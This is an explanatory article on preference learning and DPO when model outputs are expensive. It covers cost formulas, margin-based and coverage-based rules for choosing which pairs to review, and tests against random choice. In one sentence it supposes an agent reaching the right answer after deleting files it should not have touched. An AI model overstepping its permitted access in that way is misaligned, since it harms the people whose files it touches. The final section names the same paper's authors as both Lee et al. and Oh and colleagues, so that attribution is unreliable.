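# Preference learning when each model output is expensive to produce and review

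## Learning from pairs of outputs, and what each pair costs

Preference learning trains an AI model on judgements about which of two outputs is better. An output is whatever the model produces for one task, such as a chat reply, a video clip, a 3D mesh or a change to a program. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same task and a label recording which one the reviewer preferred. The best-known version of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to align ChatGPT and Claude (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

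Most of the published advice on collecting such pairs was developed for chat models. A chat model writes a reply in seconds for a cent or less, and a reader can compare two replies in a few minutes. An agent, by contrast, works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hours. The full record of its actions and observations on one task is called a trajectory, and producing one is called a rollout. An expert may need an hour or more to decide which of two trajectories went better. Because each comparison is so expensive, a developer can collect only a few, and the choice of what to generate and what to show a reviewer matters a good deal.

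### Why reviewers compare instead of scoring

Developers use preferences when a task has no answer key. Nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a well-organised code change, but people can often recognise both. Lambert emphasises in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it.

That explains why developers ask for judgements, but not why they ask for comparisons, since a reviewer could instead give each output a mark out of ten. Marks seem to contain more information, because you can derive a ranking from two marks but can't recover the marks from the ranking. According to the data processing inequality in information theory, processing a dataset cannot add information to it, so estimates from rankings should never be better than estimates from marks.

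*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) accepts the inequality but rejects the earlier step, which assumes that ranking a person's marks gives the same data as asking that person to compare. This is true only if both kinds of judgement have the same kind of error, and the paper's experiments show that they do not. An earlier paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), found across a variety of tasks that a single mark is often significantly noisier than a single comparison. One reviewer may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same reviewer's marks may drift over an afternoon. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates only when their own noise was low enough. Work from 2014 and 2015 could hardly settle whether that holds for two four-hour agent runs, which a reviewer has to keep in mind side by side.

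In practice the two overlap. Many interfaces ask how much better the preferred output is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the team usually reduces this grade to a winner and a loser before training. Even if both outputs are wrong, the model can still learn something from the less wrong one.

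### From comparisons to a reward

To train on pairs, a developer needs a link between "people preferred this one" and a number that training can push up. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that every output *y* for a task *x* has a hidden reward R(x, y), and that the chance of a reviewer preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

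P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the reviewer picks each output half the time. If they differ by 1, the reviewer picks the better output 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons alone can't determine how good an output is in absolute terms.

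The strong assumption is that one number per output is enough to represent preferences. Lambert's lecture lists reasons to doubt it: preferences shift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with a person preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Long outputs make the problem worse because they can differ in more ways. If one agent run reaches the right answer after deleting files it should not have touched, and another is careful but leaves the job half done, the label records only which run was preferred.

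The older route from pairs to a better model has two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing to replace them with a single one. First the developer trains a reward model, a network that reads a task and an output and returns a score. Usually it is a copy of the language model with one extra layer that produces a number. Writing y⁺ for the preferred output and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises the average over all pairs of

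−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

This loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected output higher and close to zero when it scores the preferred output much higher. Minimising it finds the rewards that make the observed labels most likely.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs. It maximises

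average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy would wander off to outputs unlike any the reviewers compared, where the reward model's scores mean little.

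This second stage needs new outputs throughout training, which is a problem when they are expensive. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training uses the scores to update the policy, which then generates more. Generating ten thousand outputs costs $100 at a cent each and $100,000 at $10 each, not counting human review.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and of the generating during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the objective above, namely that its best possible policy π* has an exact form:

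π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probability for each output and scale it up according to the reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. It runs over every output the model could possibly produce, so nobody can compute it, and on its own the formula is not much use. But it can be solved for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

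The Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same task. Z(x) depends on the task and not on the output, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* gives the DPO loss, the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

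The expression inside σ is the difference in reward between the two outputs, computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to them. This difference is called the implicit reward margin.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every ratio is 1, the margin is 0, and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update gives more weight to the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

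DPO applies to other kinds of output with small changes. For an agent, *y* is a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote. Diffusion video generators build a clip by removing noise step by step and do not readily give a probability for the result. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers instead use the model's prediction error on the clip, treating a smaller error as a higher probability.

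Learning from pairs suits expensive outputs because, once the pairs exist, a developer can train on them as often as needed without another rollout. The developer pays for generation only when building the dataset.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Whether the expense of producing and reviewing outputs recurs depends on where they come from. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the current policy. Off-policy data come from another model, an older version of the policy, or people. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts outputs from a recent checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the policy) as on-policy, and Lambert reports that practitioners stretch the term to include anything from the current family of models.

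People argue for on-policy data because a model should learn from its own mistakes. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the outputs in its training pairs. If the policy would almost never produce either output in a pair, the label has little to do with the errors the policy does make. Lambert treats the need for on-policy pairs as a working assumption of the field, but concedes that there is little public documentation for it.

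*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy pairs directly and found that the better choice varied by model. It trained several language models for two rounds each, using off-policy pairs in both rounds, on-policy pairs in both, or one followed by the other in either order. Llama-3 gained more from on-policy pairs in both rounds, while Phi-2, a small model, gained more from off-policy pairs in both. Zephyr did best when it started with off-policy pairs and then switched to on-policy ones. The paper's explanation is that a model must first acquire preferences it lacks, which better outputs from elsewhere help it do, and only later benefits from refining its own outputs.

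Using a public off-policy dataset avoids the cost of generating outputs. On-policy outputs become outdated as the policy changes, so a developer who wants current ones must pay for new outputs each round. Fully online methods also need a judge available during training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch from the current policy before a training round starts and mixes it with existing off-policy pairs. This is a convenience for a chat model, but it may determine how many rounds a project can afford when each output costs $10 or $100.

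### A cost model for comparisons

Two prices govern the rest. The generation cost *g* is the price of producing one output. The review cost *r* is the price of one human comparison. Suppose the developer generates *m* candidates for a task, picks two of them and sends those two to a reviewer. The comparison then costs mg + r, and a budget *B* buys

B / (mg + r)

comparisons. The smallest possible *m* is 2. A developer who goes higher hopes to find a more useful pair in the larger candidate pool, and pays for the outputs that no reviewer ever sees.

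For agents, *g* is mostly the cost of running the model over a long context. A coding agent feeds its whole history back into the model at every step, which is why *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found about a thousand times as many tokens in agent tasks as in chats about code. The environment also costs money, because each run needs its own sandbox with the right version of the software, and a code change needs a build and a test run. Ordinary tasks still cost little. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), four agent set-ups averaged between $0.10 and $0.55 per task over 300 tasks, so a $10 run is a long one.

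The main expense in reviewing agent work is usually a qualified person's time. To compare two code changes properly, a reviewer has to know the code base, read both changes and probably run them. Comparing two research reports requires checking their claims. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts took over an hour for each comparison of professional documents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares 109 minutes of review on those tasks with the roughly 4.5 minutes GPT-5 takes to produce a draft.

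With video, the balance can shift toward generation. Energy use grows nearly with the square of a clip's resolution and length, according to findings cited in *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026). That paper estimates that one clip uses 24 watt-hours on the graphics processor, but about 100 in total once idle hardware, data-centre overheads, training and storage are included, so processor time alone would understate *g* for a developer with its own machines. In *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025), generating one 720p clip with the open model CogVideoX took 550 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor. *Dual-IPO* (2025), which describes a preference-training method for video, reports that generating and automatically evaluating clips was the main practical bottleneck, ahead of the training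 algorithm.

Short clips are quick to review. Professional annotators working for Du and colleagues needed about 20 seconds per five-second video and labelled 9,788 pairs in about ten days.

3D models fall somewhere in between. The generator has to produce a shape and its surface textures, and someone has to render the object from several sides before anyone can judge it. A glance at the front view is quick but will miss a hole in the back. If the mesh has to work in a game or on a 3D printer, the reviewer must also open it in the relevant software, and *r* approaches that of a code review.

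### The same budget in three settings

An example shows the effect of the two prices. Its figures are invented and stay the same whenever the example reappears. A developer has $20,000, and a review costs $150, which pays for about two hours of a specialist's time at $75 an hour.

| Kind of output | *g* | *r* | Comparisons at *m* = 2 | Comparisons at *m* = 8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | $0.01 | $1 | 19,607 | 18,518 | about 6% |
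| Agent runs | $10 | $150 | 117 | 86 | about 26% |
| Generation-heavy outputs | $100 | $50 | 80 | 23 | about 71% |

In the chat setting, generating six extra candidates per comparison adds almost nothing to the cost. In the agent setting, it shrinks an already small dataset by about a quarter. In the generation-heavy setting, which could represent long high-resolution video or designs that need a lengthy simulation, most of the money goes to generating outputs that nobody reviews.

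Going from two candidates to eight reduces the number of comparisons by a fraction 6g / (8g + r). This fraction depends only on the ratio of *g* to *r*, not on the size of the budget or the absolute cost of an output. A coding task with outputs at $0.55 each and a $150 expert review loses about 2% of its comparisons, less than chat does, because the review accounts for nearly all of the cost.

Short video clips can fall in the generation-heavy row even though they are cheap. *TasteRoute* (2026) lists catalogue prices per second of silent 720p video, including $0.01 for LongCat Video Distilled and $0.14 for Grok Imagine Video 1.5. At the higher price, a five-second clip costs $0.70. Reviewing two clips for 20 seconds each costs $0.33, assuming an annotator is paid $30 an hour. Generating eight candidates per comparison instead of two then yields about 71% fewer comparisons for the same budget,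 the same loss as in the invented example. At the lower price, the loss is still about 41%. Du and colleagues say reliable judgements often require several reviewers per pair, which would reduce both losses.

To break even, a pair picked from eight candidates has to be (8g + r) / (2g + r) times as useful for training as a pair taken without picking. That ratio is 1.06 for the chat replies, 1.35 for the agent runs and 3.4 for the generation-heavy outputs. A selection method that makes each comparison 20% more useful is therefore worth its cost for the chat replies, but not for the agent runs or the generation-heavy outputs.

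Much of the literature on selecting comparisons assumes the first case. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) state the assumption explicitly. They argue that because generating more candidates is relatively cheap and labels are expensive, a developer should generate a large pool and label only the most informative pairs. They tested the idea on synthetic problems, film-review text and chat, where the premise is sound. Their argument does not show that the approach would work where generation costs a hundred times more relative to labeling.

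The simple formula leaves some things out, including one that favours large pools. It assumes that every comparison needs its own pool, but a developer can draw several comparisons from the same one. If a developer produces eight generation-heavy outputs for one task and reviewers compare four pairs of them, the pool costs $800 and the reviews cost $200. That is $250 per comparison, the same as at *m* = 2. The budget again buys 80 comparisons, but they cover 20 tasks instead of 80.

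Another omission has the opposite effect and makes the nominal price too low, because not every labelled pair is useful. Only 10.9% of the pairs that Du and colleagues collected had both a clear difference between the two videos and a preferred video that was good in its own right. If the other pairs had no value, which is too harsh an assumption, each useful pair would have cost about nine times the nominal price.

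### How developers get preference data in 2026

The leading companies mostly don't disclose how they collect human preferences or in what proportion they mix human and AI judgements. According to Lambert's chapter on preference data, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

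Lambert gives the fullest available description of how developers buy preference data. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor and they agree on long written instructions for the annotators. The vendor then delivers labelled pairs in weekly batches. A smaller contract might be worth around $500,000 and run for six weeks, with much of the early data wasted while both sides work out what they want. Developers have to book mathematics and coding annotators weeks ahead. On-policy data is hard to collect under a fixed contract because the policy keeps changing. If training is going poorly, a team may end up paying for comparisons between outputs of a model it already considers inadequate.

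Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the price of a single human preference at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10. Even at $10 each, a $500,000 contract buys 50,000 comparisons. At $150 each, the price in the invented agent example, it would buy 3,333, with nothing left to generate the trajectories.

Developers of agents therefore often look for a training signal that needs no reviewer, and in programming, tests provide one. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent whose basic reward was 1 if its final code change passed the project's tests and 0 if it failed, with a deduction for overlong runs. The agent produced ten complete trajectories for each problem, with contexts of up to 131,000 tokens. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on SWE-bench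 Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 11% to 39%. About a third of that gain came from an initial round of fine-tuning on the agent's own successful runs. Nobody had to compare trajectories, but preparing the tasks still took work. The team cut 21,336 candidate tasks to 7,249, partly by running tests 50 times and removing tasks with inconsistent results. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test, and a change can pass them all and still be one that no maintainer would want.

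Where no test exists, an automatic score can replace it. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for "deep research", which means searching the web at length to answer a hard question. Its developers chose DPO because online reinforcement learning was too expensive. They generated several trajectories per task, scored them automatically, and paired each of the two best with each of the two worst. After they dropped pairs with tied scores, about 21,000 remained. Having experts compare that many pairs at $150 each would have cost a little over $3 million.

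The most general substitute for a human reviewer is an AI judge, a model that scores or compares outputs. Lambert puts the price of one such judgement at under a cent, but that is for chat. Judging a 131,000-token trajectory costs more, perhaps 40 cents at an assumed $3 per million tokens, which is still hundreds of times cheaper than the specialist. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Noise averages out over many comparisons, but training passes the judge's consistent bias on to the policy.

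## Choosing which comparisons to send for review

A developer who wants human judgements can still choose which pairs people see. Eight outputs for one task form 28 possible pairs, so a hundred tasks give 2,800, of which the budget may cover a hundred. Active learning means using the model in training to choose which examples people label next. With preference data it usually runs as a loop:

1. The developer samples some tasks and generates two or more outputs for each. These form the candidate pool.
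2. An acquisition rule, which is a formula, gives every pair in the pool a score for how useful its label should be.
3. Reviewers compare the highest-scoring pairs.
4. The developer trains the policy on the labels collected so far, then generates a fresh pool from the new policy, or stops because the money has run out.

A developer can also pick all the pairs in a single round, before any reviewer starts. This is easier to organise with a data vendor, but it rules out any selection formula that needs labels from earlier rounds.

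### How informative a label is

A label is worth little if anyone could have guessed it. The Bradley–Terry model puts a number on this. Let d be the true difference in reward between two outputs, so that a reviewer prefers the first with probability p = σ(d). Suppose *n* reviewers compare this pair. The share who prefer the first output will be close to p, with variance p(1−p)/n. The developer wants d, however, and has to convert an error in the share into an error in d. The slope of the logistic function at d also happens to be p(1−p), and dividing the variance by the square of the slope gives

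variance of the estimate of d ≈ [p(1−p)/n] / [p(1−p)]² = 1 / (n · p(1−p))

Each label therefore adds p(1−p) to the precision of the estimate. Statisticians call this quantity the label's Fisher information.

| Chance *p* of preferring the first output | Reward difference | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 45 |
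| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 405 |

A label on an evenly matched pair is worth about 25 labels on a pair where 99 reviewers in 100 would agree.

Taken alone, this formula would make two identical outputs the best pair of all, since p is then exactly 0.5. The trouble is that it measures how well a label pins down the difference between *these two* outputs, while the developer wants to learn something that carries over to others. Suppose each output has a list of features φ(x, y), and its reward is a weighted sum of them. What a label teaches about the weights then depends on the difference between the two lists, g = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The information from one label becomes a matrix,

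p(1−p) · g gᵀ

which is the form that Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, work with. For identical outputs g is zero, and so is the information. If two code changes differ only in how well the agent commented them, the label bears on the value of comments and leaves the value of thorough tests as uncertain as before. In DPO there are no hand-made features, but the gradient of the implicit reward margin can stand in for g. It lists how much the margin would move if each parameter of the policy changed slightly.

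A good pair has an uncertain result and outputs that differ in a way earlier pairs have not covered. Most published rules are based mainly on one of these two conditions.

### Rules based on the margin

In DPO, the developer can use the implicit reward margin to predict the result of every comparison without training a separate reward model. The simplest selection rules sort pairs by that margin, but they differ on whether to choose the pairs with the largest or smallest margins.

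*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, APL, that selects pairs with large margins. APL can start by choosing prompts. For each prompt, the developer samples several replies and estimates the policy's entropy as the average of −log π(y | x) over those replies. High entropy means that the policy spreads its probability over many different replies, which the paper treats as a sign of uncertainty about the prompt. The developer keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and, from those, sends the pairs with the largest absolute margin for review. This is meant to find pairs that the policy confidently misorders, which produce large corrections because DPO gives misordered pairs more weight.

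The method beat random choice in tests by Muldrew and colleagues. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to write positive film reviews and one to summarise Reddit posts, using labels from GPT-4. On film reviews, the win rate against the starting model after 256 labels was 0.82 with large-margin pairs and 0.76 with random ones. After 768 labels, the rates were 0.90 and 0.88. On summaries, the win rate against human-written summaries after 512 labels was 0.60 with large-margin pairs and 0.56 with random ones. Each figure is an average over nine runs. Adding the entropy step helped a little on film reviews but not consistently elsewhere, and they recommend leaving it out.

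Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found the opposite. They generated eight replies to each of 20,000 instructions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, chose pairs by margin, and had a reward model label them. Small-margin pairs produced the best policy, followed by random pairs and then large-margin pairs. The ranking was the same whether they were choosing one of the 28 possible pairs for an instruction or choosing which instructions to use. Training on all 20,000 pairs produced a worse policy than training on only the 15,000 with the smallest margins.

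Over three rounds of data collection, the small-margin policy kept improving, while the random-choice policy levelled off and then declined. Yang and colleagues also varied how they split 30,000 instructions among the rounds. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies' replies against its own. Starting with 15,000 instructions and ending with 5,000 gave a win rate of 13.5%, compared with 12.1% for the reverse order. They suggest that a better early policy produces better material for the later rounds.

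### Why the two margin rules conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different starting points. A margin is only the policy's estimate of p, and it is useful only once the policy has learned from some labels. Muldrew and colleagues began with a model that had not been trained on any preferences and stopped at a few hundred labels. Yang and colleagues began with one already trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs, a difference they point out themselves. By then the policy tends to be right where it is confident, so a label on a large-margin pair mostly confirms what the policy has learned.

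The size of the DPO update makes the point more exactly. The weight on a pair equals the probability that the policy gave to the result that did *not* occur. If the policy puts the first output's chances at 90%, the weight is 0.9 when the reviewer disagrees and 0.1 when the reviewer agrees. For a pair the policy considers even, the weight is 0.5 whatever the reviewer answers. The large-margin pair therefore brings the larger average update only if the policy is wrong about such pairs more than half the time. An untrained policy is wrong about half the time, so on this count the large-margin rule at best breaks even at the start and then loses ground. The gains that Muldrew and colleagues measured may have another cause, perhaps that outputs with a large margin between them also tend to differ more, so that g is larger. (Average update size is only a rough guide to learning, so this does not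 refute their explanation.)

A third group, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), saw the reversal within a single experiment in *ActiveDPO*. On Llama-2, APL, one of their comparison methods, did well early on but ended up worse than random choice. They give the same reason, that choosing pairs with large margins finds mistakes while the reward estimate is poor but only easy cases once it improves. On Gemma-2B, though, APL continued to perform well.

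Neither rule can help with the first batch, because every margin starts at zero and there is nothing to sort. Accordingly, Muldrew and colleagues found no difference between their rules and random choice after the first 128 labels. With a budget of 117 agent comparisons, as in the invented example, a developer who collected them all at once would not benefit from either rule.

### Rules based on coverage

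ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, looks at how the outputs in a pair differ. The developer computes g for every candidate pair from the policy's gradients, and keeps a matrix V, the sum of g gᵀ over all the pairs chosen so far. The score of a new pair is

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

which is high if g points in a direction that the earlier pairs have barely touched. The developer updates V after each choice, so even within one batch the next pair has to differ from the last.

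Gradients of a language model have billions of entries, so the method takes them only for LoRA, a small set of add-on weights that developers often train in place of the full model, and compresses them by random projection to 8,192 numbers. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise the length of the replies would influence which comparisons it selects. The paper contradicts itself on whether the unscaled rule favours short replies or long ones. Scaling improved results on long-form question answering and made little difference on summaries, where the replies are all about the same length. Agent trajectories can run to five steps or five hundred, so a developer would have to check the effect of scaling again before using the rule on them.

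Lin and colleagues selected 50 pairs per round from 3,000 candidates and reported higher average rewards than random choice on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The advantage was smaller for the larger model. They scored pairs with the model in training, and a separate test supports that decision. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Comparisons that a developer chose for an earlier model may therefore be a poor choice for a newer one.

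### The trace criterion

Han and colleagues start from the end of the process. They ask how far the trained policy will fall short of the best possible one, measured by the objective of reward minus the price of moving away from the reference model. With *n* labels, they prove that the shortfall is proportional, up to constants, to

tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n

Here the matrix I measures how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to a parameter change in each direction, and Σ is the average of g gᵀ over the chosen pairs. The trace, tr, is the sum of the product's diagonal entries. It is large when the chosen pairs hardly vary along a direction that strongly affects the policy's behaviour. The proof gives both an upper bound for DPO and a lower bound for any method trained on the same comparisons, so reducing the trace is the right goal, at least under the paper's assumptions.

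A case with two directions shows what the criterion does. Suppose a coding agent's changes differ in correctness and in readability, and the policy's behaviour is four times as sensitive to the first, so I = diag(4, 1). The developer can devote a share *a* of the comparisons to correctness and the rest to readability, so Σ = diag(a, 1−a). The trace is then

4/a + 1/(1−a)

An even split, with a = 1/2, gives a trace of 8 + 2 = 10. Dividing the comparisons in proportion to importance, with a = 4/5, also gives 5 + 5 = 10. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4/a² = 1/(1−a)², so a = 2/3, and the trace falls to 6 + 3 = 9. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the importances, here 2 to 1. Readability gets a larger share of the comparisons than its share of the importance because the first few comparisons in a neglected direction reduce the trace so much.

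Since the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, lowering the trace from 10 to 9 means that 90 well-chosen labels give the same shortfall as 100 evenly split ones, a modest saving. With two directions, the best design can at most halve the number of labels that an even split needs, however unequal the importances are. The criterion saves more labels when the alternative is lopsided. If only 5% of the comparisons concerned correctness, the trace would be about 81, and the developer would need nine times as many labels as with the best split.

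A developer with few labels can apply the criterion from the first batch. The quantity I depends on the best possible policy, which nobody has yet, but Han and colleagues substitute the reference model and prove that this makes little difference if the two are close. Σ leaves out the weight p(1−p), so the developer doesn't need to estimate which output would win. Han and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, which keeps the weight from falling to zero and lets the constants in the proof absorb it. But leaving out the weight also means that a comparison with a predictable winner counts as much as a close one if the outputs differ in the same way.

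Zhao and Jun keep the p(1−p) weight and add a rule that accounts for both conditions. They compute a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference, then score the pair as the interval's half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated difference. A pair with an estimate of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, because the whole interval lies above zero and the order is settled. A pair with an estimate of 0.2 ± 0.4 scores +0.2 and goes to a reviewer, although its interval is much narrower. Identical outputs have an interval of zero width and are never worth sending.

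Their paper gives an example where this makes a large difference. It has *k* independent kinds of comparison, and all have a clear winner except one, where the difference is a small number ε. A rule that always picks the widest interval spreads its labels over all the kinds, so it needs on the order of k/ε² labels to get every order right. Their rule needs on the order of k + 1/ε². With 100 kinds and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

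However, getting every order right is a strange goal for someone paying $150 a comparison. If two outputs are almost equally good, mistaking one for the better does little harm. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that they have not worked out how a better reward model translates into a better policy, whereas the trace criterion at least targets the policy directly.

### Questions that a reviewer can answer

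The small-margin rule and Zhao and Jun's rule both send reviewers pairs that look nearly tied, which reviewers may find the hardest to judge. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied this problem with robots that learn from a person's choices between two movements. If a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. The paper proves that a popular rule of the time, which tries to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, reaches its optimum with two identical movements, and that the rule worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find that optimum.

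Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the highest information gain, which they write as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known)

The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second measures the person's own uncertainty. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give without hesitation.

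Suppose the developer has two equally likely theories of what reviewers value. For one pair of agent runs, the theories imply reward differences of +3 and −3. For another pair, they imply +0.2 and −0.2. Averaged over the theories, the predicted chance is 50% for both pairs, so a margin rule that uses this average would score them the same. But under either theory, a reviewer would decide the first pair the way that theory predicts 95% of the time, so the answer gives 0.72 bits of information about which theory is right. The answer on the second pair gives 0.007 bits. The first pair is about a hundred times as informative, and it is also easier to judge.

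This is consistent with the p(1−p) formula, which applies once the developer knows roughly where the true difference lies and wants to measure it more finely. Information gain also covers the earlier stage, when very different accounts of the reviewer's taste are still possible. A developer who can afford a hundred comparisons will use most of them in that stage, so the case for easy questions is stronger when reviews are expensive.

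Near-ties also lose some of their theoretical advantage when reviewers make careless mistakes. If a reviewer enters the wrong answer 20% of the time, beyond the randomness already in the Bradley–Terry model, the information from an evenly matched pair drops from 0.25 to 0.09, the same as from an error-free label on a pair with p = 0.9. Near-ties can also take longer to review. Suppose a specialist who charges $75 an hour needs two hours for a pair with p = 0.5 and one hour for a pair with p = 0.75. The second label provides three quarters of the information for $75 instead of $150. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every pair as equally costly to label. Their labels came from a reward model, which took no longer on close pairs.

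Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost of each question from its information gain, pick the question with the highest result, and stop once even that result is negative. They prove that this is the right time to stop for a learner who plans one question at a time. The developer still has to decide how many dollars a bit of information is worth, because the theory does not set this value. In simulations and in a study with a Fetch robot, people found the questions easier and the robot learned faster.

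Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe another way to make questions easier, which is to tell people what to look at. A person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee across a table. The robot then works out which aspects of the task the person demonstrated well and which they neglected. In one example, the person kept the mug away from the laptop but paid little attention to its distance from people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its guess about people, and asks for comparisons that vary the mug's distance from people, with a note explaining what it is unsure about. In simulation, starting from these revised beliefs beat standard active selection by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the revised beliefs and the notes each helped.

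Applying this to agents would be attractive because a reviewer who knows to check only the error handling might need ten minutes instead of an hour. However, Merker and colleagues treat the answer as if the person had ignored every other aspect, which is reasonable for a robot arm with a list of known features but harder to justify for a code change, which has no such list.

### Two tests against random choice

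The practical question is whether any of these rules beats picking pairs at random. Two papers from 2026 appear to give opposite answers.

Han and colleagues found that the trace criterion helped in every setting they tried. In synthetic tests, with made-up rewards and small policies that satisfy the theory exactly, the version based on the reference model did almost as well as one given the true answer, and both clearly beat uniform random choice. With 12 features and 16 candidates for each of 200 prompts, the criterion reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope, an earlier method that optimises its choice for learning the reward, and by about 60% compared with ActiveDPO. However, ActiveDPO relies on repeated updates, and here it had to choose everything in one batch.

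Their film-review test is closer to the situation of a developer with few labels. The team trained GPT-2-large on only 175 pairs, using a sentiment classifier to measure quality. In one version, they generated two replies for each of 1,000 prompts and chose which 175 prompts to label. In the other, they generated eight replies for each of 175 prompts and chose one pair per prompt. At the same distance from the reference model, both versions gave more reward than baseline datasets made up of the first 175 prompts and the first two replies to each. These baselines amount to random choice, because prompts and replies came in random order and the team repeated the tests 30 and 80 times with new samples.

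The third test is less convincing. It used 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human comparisons of chat replies, to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy trained on selected pairs did better than one trained on the first 50% or 60% of the file. If the file is ordered, for example by topic, its first half doesn't represent the whole, and a random half would also have done better. The pairs were also already labeled, so this was a test of discarding data, at a scale of 80,000 comparisons or more.

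*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection in the repeated loop. At each step, the current policy generated candidate replies, an AI judge labelled the chosen pairs, and DPO updated the policy. The active method, a version of APL, chose prompts by entropy and then pairs with large margins. The tests covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of task, and several judges of different quality, with three runs per combination.

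Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from APL over random choice. In the 27 combinations they report, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and APL in 10. Random choice won all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family, the best labellers in the study. One of those gaps was large: for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, random choice scored 0.85 and APL 0.66. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions with GPT-5 as the judge, APL ended at 0.49, slightly below the model it started from. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh outputs from the current policy are already so varied and relevant that the model can learn most of what they offer from a few chosen at random.

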